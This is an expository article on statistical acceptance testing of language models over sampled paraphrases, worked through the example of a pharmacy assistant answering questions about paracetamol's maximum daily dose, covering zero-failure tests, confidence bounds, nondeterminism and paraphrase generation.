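# Statistical acceptance testing of language models over sampled paraphrases

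## Acceptance testing when both the wording and the answer vary

Acceptance testing is a method for deciding from a sample whether a product is good enough to use. The tester fixes a rule beforehand, such as "inspect 75 pieces and accept the batch if none is defective", then draws the sample at random and follows the rule. Manufacturers have used this method for about a century. It also suits a language model, a program that writes text by choosing one small piece after another, once the tester has dealt with two complications. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and people word the same question in many ways.

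A pharmacy might plan to offer its customers a chat assistant, and some of them will ask how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500-milligram tablets, and larger amounts can damage the liver. Before launch, the pharmacy wants good evidence that the assistant rarely gets this wrong.

### The industrial origin

The method comes from the telephone industry. Dodge and Romig began *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) by asking how much inspection is worth paying for. Their unit was the lot, a collection of pieces from a common source that a producer offers for acceptance at one time. An inspector draws a random sample from the lot and classes each piece as defective or not. The lot passes if the number of defects does not exceed the *acceptance number*. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece.

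Such a rule can make two kinds of error, which Dodge and Romig (1941) named in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*. The Consumer's Risk is the chance of accepting a lot whose share of defects is the highest the consumer will tolerate. The Producer's Risk is the chance of rejecting a lot of the producer's normal quality. For lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% and a Consumer's Risk of 10%, they list several plans that protect the consumer equally well. One takes 75 pieces and allows no defects; another takes 170 and allows two. But if normal output is 0.45% defective, the first plan rejects 28.7% of lots of normal quality and the second rejects 4.2%.

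NIST's handbook page *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the first use of acceptance sampling to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military had to sample because firing every bullet would have left none to ship. Bell had used sampling earlier (Dodge and Romig date their first scheme to 1924), but the war spread the practice. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes how the wartime plans later evolved into a military standard.

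### What takes the place of the lot

A *request* is what a pharmacy customer wants to know, here the maximum daily dose. A *wording*, or paraphrase, is a text that expresses the request, and an *answer* is one output the model produces for one wording. The counterpart of the lot, or crate of parts, is the set of all answers the model would give to all wordings of the request.

This lot is unlimited, so when the sample fails, nobody can inspect the remainder, and the system goes back to its developers instead. The arithmetic is easier because drawing an answer does not deplete the lot. Other conditions still apply unchanged. Dodge and Romig wanted every piece in a lot to be produced under the same essential conditions, which for the assistant means one version of the model, one set of instructions from the pharmacy and one set of sampling settings. If the supplier updates the model during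 the test, the tester has sampled from two lots.

The counterpart of a defect is an answer that fails under the *failure rule*, the written criterion for which answers pass and which fail. The pharmacy's rule might be that an answer fails if it gives a maximum above 4 grams in 24 hours or gives no maximum. The *judge* applies the rule and can be a pharmacist, a short program, or another language model. Judges of free text make mistakes, and these change the calculation because Dodge and Romig assumed an inspector who never overlooks a defect.

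### Why the answer is random

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before the next step. Suppose the correct dose is 4 grams. If the model assigns a probability of 97% to "4" and 2% to "6" where the number belongs, about one answer in fifty will say 6 grams.

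A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). A low T concentrates the probability on those tokens. At T = 0 the software takes the top token, which should produce the same answer every time.

In practice, a model often gives different outputs when the same prompt is repeated at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

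The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Users cannot control the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is. The tokens' scores then differ in their last digits, which can change the top token when two are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Such changes are rare per step, but an answer has many steps, and 53.8% of the answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers trained the model to reduce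 the effect.

The size of the effect depends on the system. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes the variation that remains at temperature 0 as confined to the few items for which two options are almost equally likely. The rounding persists above temperature 0. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that it shifts the token probabilities, mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9.

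Engineers can remove the effect, but the model then runs more slowly. With software that keeps the order of addition constant, all 1,000 of He's texts were identical. In a separate speed trial, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. A tester who rents a model usually cannot install such software, and may not be able to set the temperature to 0 either. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends. Most of OpenAI's reasoning models also reject the setting, according to a list a user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

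Acceptance testing still works despite this, because it requires only that the test answers come from the same random process as the answers customers will get. But it does mean that a few identical repeats prove little. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores did not change with batch size for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, smaller batches changed the scores at more than half of the steps.

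### The two-stage draw

The wording varies because customers choose their own words, which the pharmacy cannot know in advance. This matters because a model can be right under one wording and wrong under another with the same meaning. The *paraphrase distribution* gives the probability of each wording. During the test, a *paraphrase generator* produces the wordings in place of customers.

Random sampling also allows the tester to generalise from the sampled wordings to the others. Dodge and Romig pictured it as drawing numbered chips, one for each piece in the lot, from a thoroughly mixed bowl. If a tester just writes down twenty wordings that come to mind, the sample isn't random, and no formula can determine how well it represents the other wordings.

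Suppose only three wordings exist. Each has a *wording failure rate*, which is the probability that a new answer to that wording fails.

| Wording | Probability of being drawn | Wording failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult? | 50% | 0.2% |
| How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets can an adult take in a day? | 30% | 1% |
| paracetamol whats the most an adult can have in 24 hrs | 20% | 6% |

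The test draws in two stages. First the generator draws a wording, then the model draws an answer to it. The probability that the resulting answer fails is the *average failure rate*, the wording failure rates weighted by how often each wording comes up:

p = 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

Each newly drawn pair of wording and answer fails with this probability, even if some wordings fail more often than others. So if the tester draws n pairs independently, with one answer to each drawn wording, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The tester can therefore use the same calculations as in factory acceptance sampling. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language based on this idea. The user describes a distribution of prompts, the program draws prompts independently,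 and the count of acceptable answers gives an interval for the probability of an acceptable answer.

The simplification fails if the tester counts several answers to the same wording as independent draws. In the example, once one answer has failed, the wording was probably the third one, and a second answer to the same wording fails with probability 4.7%, compared with 1.6% for an answer to a newly drawn wording. The *within-wording correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence from 0, where sharing a wording makes no difference, to 1, where answers to the same wording always pass or fail together. Here ρ = (0.047 − 0.016) / (1 − 0.016), about 0.03. If a model always gave the same answer to the same wording, ρ would be 1 and a second answer would add no information. The average failure rate would still make sense as the share of wordings, weighted by probability, that the model gets wrong.

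### The test as a hypothesis test

The pharmacy now chooses a *threshold*, the failure rate that the assistant must be shown to lie below. Let it be 1%. In the language of statistics, the test sets a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data speak strongly against it, against an alternative:

H₀: p ≥ 1%  
H₁: p < 1%

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up the certification of language models in the same way. The null hypothesis is that the system is not good enough, and it stands until the sample makes it hard to believe. The direction matters because, if the hypotheses were reversed, a test with few samples would favour the system. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving ten answers without a failure, and the tester would then have found no evidence against it.

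*False acceptance* means passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the threshold. *False rejection* means failing one that is good enough. They correspond to the Consumer's Risk and the Producer's Risk, and to type I and type II errors, respectively.

Suppose the pharmacy draws 299 pairs and passes the assistant only if no answer fails. This is a *zero-failure test*, with an acceptance number of 0. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%, and worse systems pass less often. The assistant in the table, with a failure rate of 1.6%, would pass 0.8% of the time. The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in a thousand answers, a tenth of the rate the pharmacy allows, still fails the test 26% of the time. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number would reject such a system less often, as it did for the telephone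 parts.

Setting the two risks is a matter of judgement. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objected to fixing them by convention and wrote that setting two risks is unacceptable unless they depend on lot size and the other parameters of the problem. By that reasoning, a 5% chance of false acceptance that suits a trial in one shop may be too high for an assistant with a million customers.

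The same test can be stated using an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the sample that falls below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests, say 5%. With no failures in 299 draws, the bound is 0.997%, and the system passes because this is below 1%. A single failure would raise the bound above 1.5%.

### What 95% confidence means

A tester who passes the assistant this way can report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly applied this procedure to systems with failure rates of 1% or more, at most 5% of those tests would end in a pass. It is not the probability that this particular assistant has a failure rate below 1%.

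Dodge and Romig wrote in 1929 that a consumer would really like a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. That share depends partly on how often the producer submits bad lots, which can't be estimated from a sample of one lot. So they guaranteed only a limit on the chance that a bad lot will be accepted if it is submitted.

The test's 95% confidence level can differ widely from the probability that a system that passes is safe. Suppose a thousand systems take the 299-draw test, of which 900 are bad, with a failure rate of 1%, and 100 are good, with a rate of 0.1%. About 45 bad systems and 74 good ones pass, so 38% of those that pass are bad. If 900 are good and 100 are bad instead, that share drops below 1%, even though the test and its confidence level are the same. Estimating the probability that the assistant is safe therefore also requires evidence about what sort of systems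 come up for testing.

### Why a benchmark score measures something else

A benchmark is a standard set of test items. Each item commonly has one fixed prompt, which the tester runs once, and the score is the share of items the model gets right. If the paracetamol item uses the first wording in the table, the tester is testing a prompt that fails 0.2% of the time, while customers face a failure rate of 1.6%. Running that prompt 299 times would not help, because the tester would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and further runs would only estimate the 0.2% more precisely. *M-GATE* ran its grammar task three times at each model's default temperature. Such repeats show how much a score varies between runs, but not how much it would vary with the wording.

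With only one answer per prompt, a tester cannot tell whether a failure came from the wording or from chance in sampling the answer. Either can be the larger source of variation, depending on what is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, took 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. These percentages will not carry over to the pharmacy, because several of the prompts differed in strategy as well as wording, and inventing uses for a bottle is very different from stating a dose.

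Benchmarks also average over items. A model that answers 99% of a thousand medical questions correctly may still get a question about paracetamol wrong. That hardly matters for ranking models on a broad subject, but the pharmacy has to decide whether the model handles one particular request well enough, however its customers word it.

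## Stating the claim: which failure rate, over which wordings

Before sampling any answers, the pharmacy has to write down the claim it wants the test to support. The claim is that when the assistant is asked for an adult's maximum daily dose of paracetamol, fewer than 1% of its answers, averaged over the paraphrase distribution, give a higher maximum than the label. The pharmacy wants to make this claim with 95% confidence.

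The 95% confidence level means that the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting an assistant whose failure rate is 1% or more. It is not the chance that customers will see no failures. An assistant that fails just under 1% of the time satisfies the claim, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one of its first 299 customers gets a wrong answer.

### What counts as a failure

"The label" has to mean a particular label, because maximum doses differ between countries. The leaflet for 500 mg tablets from Boots (2024), a British pharmacy chain, sets a limit of 8 tablets in 24 hours for people aged 16 and over, and 4 tablets for children aged 10 to 15. In the United States, Tylenol Extra Strength caplets also contain 500 mg, but the limit is 6 a day unless a doctor directs otherwise. The Canadian limit is 4,000 mg, and Tylenol's *Pain Relief Dosing Directions for Adults* warns that it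 differs from the American one. An answer of "eight tablets" therefore passes under the British label but fails under the American one. The pharmacy in this example is British, so it uses the limit of 8 tablets, or 4 grams.

The maximum number of tablets depends on their strength. NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* also lists 1 g tablets, with a maximum of four a day, so a customer who has these and reads "eight tablets" could take double the limit. The pharmacy therefore counts "eight tablets" as a pass only if the question or the answer specifies 500 mg. According to the same page, people under 50 kg may need a lower dose, so a customer who mentions weighing 45 kg is making a different request, which the claim does not cover.

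The rule sketched earlier also counted answers that give no maximum as failures. The pharmacy now drops that part, because unhelpful answers and dangerous ones call for different thresholds. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, similarly recommends measuring the components of a concept separately. But an assistant that always replies "please read the packet" would now pass with a perfect score, so the pharmacy needs a second claim about usefulness, for instance that at least 90% of answers give the label's maximum.

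Even the narrower rule counts an answer of nine tablets and an answer of twenty as one failure each. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a system departs from its specification, from safety, which concerns failures that do unacceptable harm. A reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. The pharmacy could add a claim that sets a much lower threshold for the rate of answers giving at least twice the label's maximum.

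Chatbots do make dosing errors. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues gave six free chatbots three cases about antibiotics for patients with failing kidneys (*User Beware*, 2026). When one investigator repeated the same prompts three times in new sessions, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% of the lowest dose for the medical tool OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, September 2026) reported that OpenEvidence had made mistakes in dosing a heart medicine. Neither result gives a failure rate for paracetamol dosing, a far easier question whose answer is printed on the packet.

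### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Write D(w) for the probability that the paraphrase distribution gives to wording w, and f(w) for the wording failure rate of w. The average failure rate is

p = Σ D(w) f(w),

where the sum runs over all wordings. With a threshold θ, a level t and a share q, a tester might mean any of these:

| Claim | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | p < θ | Fewer than 1% of answers fail, averaged over wordings |
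| Share of wordings | P(f(W) > t) ≤ q, with W drawn from D | At most 1% of wordings fail more than 5% of the time |
| Every wording | f(w) ≤ t for every w with D(w) > 0 | No wording fails more than 5% of the time |
| Every request | pᵣ < θ for each request r | The average failure rate is below 1% for paracetamol, and for ibuprofen, and for each other medicine in the set |

The share claim weights wordings by their probability, so "1% of wordings" means wordings that together make up 1% of draws.

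The average claim limits how common bad wordings can be. If wordings that fail at least 10% of the time made up 10% of draws, they alone would bring the average to at least 1%. In general, the share of wordings with a failure rate of t or more is at most p/t. A strict enough share claim also implies the average claim, because p is at most q + (1 − q)t. With q and t both at 0.5%, this bound is 0.9975%.

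Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use similar quantities for queries of any kind. Their elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to one query shows a given behaviour, and their behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which this chance exceeds a chosen level. Their worst-query risk, which they forecast from smaller tests, is the highest elicitation probability among n sampled queries, so it tends to rise with n. The every-wording claim is stronger because it covers all the wordings that could come up.

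The every-request claim matters once the assistant answers more than one question. Suppose it handles twenty dose questions, fails 0.2% of the time on nineteen of them, and fails 15% of the time on the one about paracetamol. The mean over the twenty is 0.94%, below the threshold, but the assistant is unfit to answer customers who ask about paracetamol. The mean also depends on how often customers ask each question. If half of them ask about paracetamol and the rest ask about the other medicines, the mean weighted by use is 7.6%.

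The paraphrase distribution is part of the claim because p depends on it. In the earlier example, the average failure rate over the three wordings was 1.6%. If the wordings had probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% instead of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average would be 0.69%, and the same assistant would satisfy the claim. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use an *operational profile*, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress that the same software can be more or less reliable under different profiles.

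A claim about a fixed list of wordings is different again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for benchmarks, separating benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score.

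### Three systems with the same average

Suppose three assistants each fail 1% of the time, averaged over wordings. The uniform assistant fails 1% of the time on every wording. The patchy assistant fails 10% of the time on a tenth of wordings and never on the rest. The all-or-nothing assistant always fails on 1% of wordings and never on the rest.

| | Uniform | Patchy | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
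| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate of the worst wording | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of wordings that fail more than 0.5% of the time | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Share that fail more than 5% of the time | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Share that fail more than 20% of the time | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure when a user sends one wording ten times | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |

The assistant that looks worst on the share claim changes with the level t. At 0.5% it is the uniform assistant, at 5% the patchy one, and at 20% the all-or-nothing one. A tester who makes a share claim therefore has to justify t as well as q.

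The last row assumes that a user draws one wording from the distribution and sends it ten times, each time in a new chat. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, for the uniform assistant and 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 6.5%, for the patchy one. For the all-or-nothing assistant it is 1%, because 1% of users see ten failures and the rest see none. The expected number of failures in ten answers is 0.1 for all three assistants, but the failures cluster differently.

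This affects whether a careful customer can catch a mistake by asking again. After the uniform assistant gives a wrong answer, repeating the question in the same words produces another wrong answer only 1% of the time, and the disagreement would warn the customer. The all-or-nothing assistant gives a wrong answer again every time, which may look like confirmation, so a customer using it would do better to reword the question.

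Real systems also differ in this way. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83% on average. The models answered repeated questions more consistently when the questions were about simple tables than when they were about logical fallacies, but their performance on the table questions varied more from question to question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rewording questions usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, even though the answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong.

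*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends reporting a system's consistency alongside its average performance. To measure consistency, it treats repeated runs of a fixed prompt as observations of a random process. Such runs would show that the patchy assistant is erratic on some wordings, but the all-or-nothing assistant would look perfectly consistent because it gives the same verdict on a wording every time.

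### What random sampling can support

The average claim is the easiest to test. Since each newly drawn pair fails with probability p, all three assistants have the same 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test with 299 draws. The test works equally well for all three but cannot be used to distinguish between them.

Random sampling can also support the share claim, because the wordings are random draws. If the tester could see each wording's failure rate directly and found none above t in 299 wordings, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of wordings are above t. But the tester sees only passes and failures, and a wording with a high failure rate can still produce a passing answer. One remedy is to collect several answers to each wording. With 59 answers, a wording that fails more than 5% of the time has at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Allowing for such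 wordings that pass all 59 times raises the number of wordings needed from 299 to 314. If all 314 × 59 = 18,526 answers pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of wordings fail more than 5% of the time.

The tester can also establish the share claim from the average failure rate, using the limit p/t. If the average is below 0.05%, fewer than 1% of wordings fail 5% of the time or more. To show such an average, it is enough to draw 5,990 wordings separately, collect one answer to each, and find no failures. This method takes fewer answers but holds the system to a stricter standard. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time on every wording easily satisfies the share claim, but it would produce about six failures in 5,990 answers and not pass.

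No sample of this kind can establish the every-wording claim. An assistant could always fail on a single wording that comes up, on average, once in 10,000 draws, and succeed on all others. A test with 299 draws would miss that wording 97% of the time and give this assistant the same results as a perfect one. Any rule that passes the perfect assistant must therefore pass the flawed one at least 97% of the time. A large enough sample would probably find this wording, but the flaw could lie in a rarer one, and there is no limit to the number of possible wordings.

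The claim is also unlikely to be true. Chaudhary and colleagues consider isolated failures inevitable in such a vast space of inputs, and cite those found by adversarial attacks. They conclude that practical certification has to be statistical.

A tester can get closer by assuming that similar wordings have similar failure rates, or that the rates of the worst wordings follow a known mathematical curve, but either assumption would need its own evidence. The pharmacy could also change the product, for example by having customers choose from twenty fixed questions instead of typing. The tester could then test each of the twenty wordings separately.

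The every-request claim also needs separate tests. If the assistant passes only when all twenty requests pass their own 299-draw tests, the chance of false acceptance is at most 5%, because an assistant with even one bad request passes that request's test at most 5% of the time. False rejection becomes the problem, because an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time on every request has only about one chance in 400 of passing all twenty tests, even though it passes any one of them 74% of the time. Testing every request therefore requires larger samples that allow some failures.

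### Deriving a threshold from use and harm

The 1% threshold used so far is just a round number. A better threshold would depend on how many people will ask and how a wrong answer would affect them. If the failure rate is p, the expected number of failures in N requests is Np. A million requests would therefore produce about 1,000 wrong answers at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 10,000 at 1%.

Not every wrong answer leads to harm. Let h be the share of failures that result in harm, and H the expected number of harmed customers that the pharmacy is prepared to accept over some period. The failure rate must then satisfy

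p ≤ H / (N × h).

Suppose one wrong answer in a hundred leads to harm and the pharmacy accepts an expected 0.1 harmed customers, or about a one-in-ten chance that anyone is harmed. For a trial with 1,000 requests, the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers is 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.01), or 1%, so the pharmacy's threshold is defensible for a small trial. The limit drops to 0.05% for 20,000 requests and 0.001% for a million.

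The least certain number here is h, because the pharmacy has to guess it. There is some reassurance in the NHS page, which describes an extra dose as unlikely to cause problems, and many customers will check the packet. But the Boots leaflet tells people who have taken too much to talk to a doctor at once even if they feel well, because serious liver damage can be delayed, so a customer who follows a bad answer may notice nothing until it is late. If h were one in twenty, the threshold for the small trial would be 0.2%. The pharmacy should write its guess next to the threshold so that others can dispute it.

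When even one failure is unacceptable, a suitable measure is reliability, the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take this definition from software engineering. If each request fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in N requests is (1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at least 95%, p can be at most about 0.051/N, or about 5 in 100 million for a million requests. A failure rate of one in a million would leave only a 37% chance of no failures over those million requests.

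Ordinary tests are far too small to verify such a threshold, since a zero-failure test would take about 58 million answers. General-purpose chatbots would need an even lower threshold. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. If each of them asked one question and 0.1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give more than 40,000 wrong answers a day.

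### What to fix before testing

The pharmacy should record the following before it draws the first test answer:

| Item | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version name, and the dates of the test |
| System prompt (the instructions that the model receives before each customer's question) | The full text, with any leaflet that the software adds |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and length limit as in the finished product, with a new chat for every question |
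| Failure rule | A maximum above 4 grams in 24 hours, with the rule for tablets of unstated strength |
| Paraphrase distribution | The generator, its settings and its filter |
| Threshold and confidence | 1% and 95% |

Some entries may be impossible to complete. Hambrick and colleagues could not name the versions behind Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, because neither was disclosed. When a version is unknown, the claim can refer only to the service as it was on certain dates.

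Because the test asks each question in a new chat, the claim covers only answers given at the start of a conversation. An assistant that gives the right dose then might give a wrong one after ten messages about a bad headache, and the test would not detect it.

The failure rule has to be settled before the test because a single borderline answer can decide the result. Suppose a system fails exactly 1% of the time and is meant to pass only if none of its 299 answers fails. The chance of false acceptance is then 5%. If the tester can always find a reason not to count a single failure, the system passes with up to one, and that chance rises to 20%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may need to refine their scoring criteria after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document each change. For an acceptance test, the pharmacy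 can refine its criteria on a batch of practice answers, settle the rule, and leave those answers out of the count.

Moving the threshold after seeing the results causes a different problem. With one failure in 299 answers, the upper confidence bound is about 1.6%, and the pharmacy can honestly report that figure. But if it then claims that 2% was always acceptable, and would have claimed the same of 3% after a worse result, no assistant could fail the test.

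## Drawing paraphrases and checking their meaning

The pharmacy's paraphrase generator produces new wordings of the request from a few *seed wordings*. It then removes candidates that are unusable or mean something different from the request, and people check the rest. Each step affects which wordings the assistant receives and how often, and therefore the failure rate that the test measures.

### Where the wordings come from

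The pharmacy might collect twenty seed questions from its counter staff, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" For each draw, a program picks one seed question at random, and a person or software rewords it.

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of paraphrase generator to test email assistants. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, rewrote requests in styles such as indirect or formal. A rule-based program converted them into four varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English. It masked names, times and addresses before the conversion and restored them afterwards, so it could not corrupt them. Paraphrases can also come from paid crowd workers or, if a company already runs a service, from logs of what its users typed.

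| Source | Cost | Variety | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Very low | Wide in principle, but the model tends to reuse stock phrases | Mostly good, but depends heavily on the kind of change |
| Rules | Almost nothing once someone has written them | Only the changes that the rules contain | Protected details survive exactly, but the result can sound artificial |
| Crowd workers | A payment for each wording | Wide, though people who see a seed tend to borrow its words | Needs checking, since workers misunderstand or rush |
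| User logs | Low for the owner, apart from privacy safeguards | What users really type | Natural by definition, but someone must pick out the messages that express the request |

The pharmacy has no logs before launch, and privacy limits access to other people's logs (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Say It Another Way*). It therefore uses a language model to generate the paraphrases.

### A complete generator and its results

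In a July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues generated paraphrases in three stages. First, GPT-4.1-mini reworded one question per call, using a prompt that contained either a randomly chosen tip, such as to reorder the clauses, or a tone, such as casual or polite. The second stage discarded any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. In the third, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the candidate and the original meant the same thing, and a smaller model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, checked whether each implied the other. A candidate had to pass both checks.

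Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K (school mathematics), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 98.0% from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). This suggests that people would still reject about 2 to 8% of the wordings that pass both automatic checks.

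The researchers tested 13 models at temperature 0 on the wordings from these four benchmarks. Average accuracy over the paraphrases was mostly within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across its paraphrases. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts, although one differing verdict is enough for a set to count, and the GSM8K sets had about eight paraphrases each.

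The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and six Qwen 3 models. All are older models, and the highest figures come from small ones. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the two rates were 3% and 15%.

Wording still matters for newer models. Chen and colleagues tested gpt-5.6-terra on questions about an email archive. It answered 92.8% correctly in their original wording, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points when the same questions were worded indirectly. On a benchmark where the model had to carry out requests with software tools, its success rate was 52.7% with the original wording and 22.4 points lower with indirect wording. Stating a dose is closer to answering questions about emails than to using software tools.

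### What makes draws independent

The binomial calculation requires each wording to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The pharmacy can do this by generating each wording in a separate call, with no memory of earlier calls and a new random choice of seed and tip. If the same wording comes up twice, both draws count.

When a model writes ten paraphrases in one call, each depends on the ones before it, so they are not ten independent draws. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions to school mathematics problems generated in separate calls with solutions listed in one call. With Qwen3-4B, 43% of the word sequences in a set of solutions were distinct with separate calls, and 68% with a single list. The lists were slightly shorter, which accounts for some of the gap, but items in a list clearly tend to be less repetitive.

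Paraphrases generated as a list in one call can also resemble each other in ways that hide failures. Suppose all ten paraphrases in a list share a style, and one call in fifty produces a style that the assistant always gets wrong, so the average failure rate is 2%. Three hundred paraphrases from separate calls would all pass only 0.2% of the time, but thirty lists of ten would all pass 55% of the time, because they contain only thirty independent chances to hit the bad style.

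Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked for five unique paraphrases per call and collected about 265,000. That suited their aim of comparing accuracy over tens of thousands of questions. Someone testing a single request could use such lists by keeping one randomly chosen item from each call. The choice must be random for the test to represent the whole list, because the first item may differ systematically from the last. Chataigner and colleagues, for example, asked for up to five paraphrases in order of preference.

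Independent draws can still lack variety. Chen and colleagues found that when they requested one rewrite at a time, the model kept reusing a stock opening. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related fault to instruction tuning. A model can describe a distribution correctly, but its answers over many separate calls do not follow it. An ordinary program, rather than the model, should therefore pick a tone at random and put it in the prompt. Using several models as generators may help less than expected, because different models also tend to produce similar outputs, according to earlier work cited in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026).

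If the generator produces a narrow range of paraphrases, the statistics are still valid, but the claim covers only those wordings, and customers may well use others.

Removing duplicates to add variety changes the distribution. In the earlier example of three wordings, the average failure rate was only 1.6% because the worst wording was also the rarest. If the tester keeps one copy of each, every wording counts for a third and the average becomes 2.4%. Removing duplicates can also make the estimate too low. If the most common wording failed 6% of the time and the rarest 0.2%, the true average would be 3.3%, but the average without duplicates would still be 2.4%.

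An acceptance test needs wordings drawn in proportion to their probability. Removing near-copies of earlier draws distorts those proportions and makes the draws dependent. The method of Chen and colleagues has both effects. They generated six candidates per call for most styles and favoured those whose opening words had appeared least often so far, which is a sensible way to cover a style broadly but does not give the sample an acceptance test needs.

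### The filter is part of the distribution

A filter that examines each candidate on its own keeps the draws independent. It still changes how often each wording comes up. If the generator produces wording w with probability G(w), the filter accepts it with probability a(w), and the tester draws again after each rejection, then w enters the test with probability

D(w) = G(w) a(w) / Σ G(v) a(v),

where the sum runs over all wordings v. In the example, suppose the filter always accepts the first two wordings but accepts "paracetamol whats the most an adult can have in 24 hrs" only a quarter of the time. The probabilities become 59%, 35% and 6%, and the average failure rate drops from 1.6% to 0.82%. The same assistant now satisfies the 1% claim, because the filter has removed most of the hurried typing that it handles badly.

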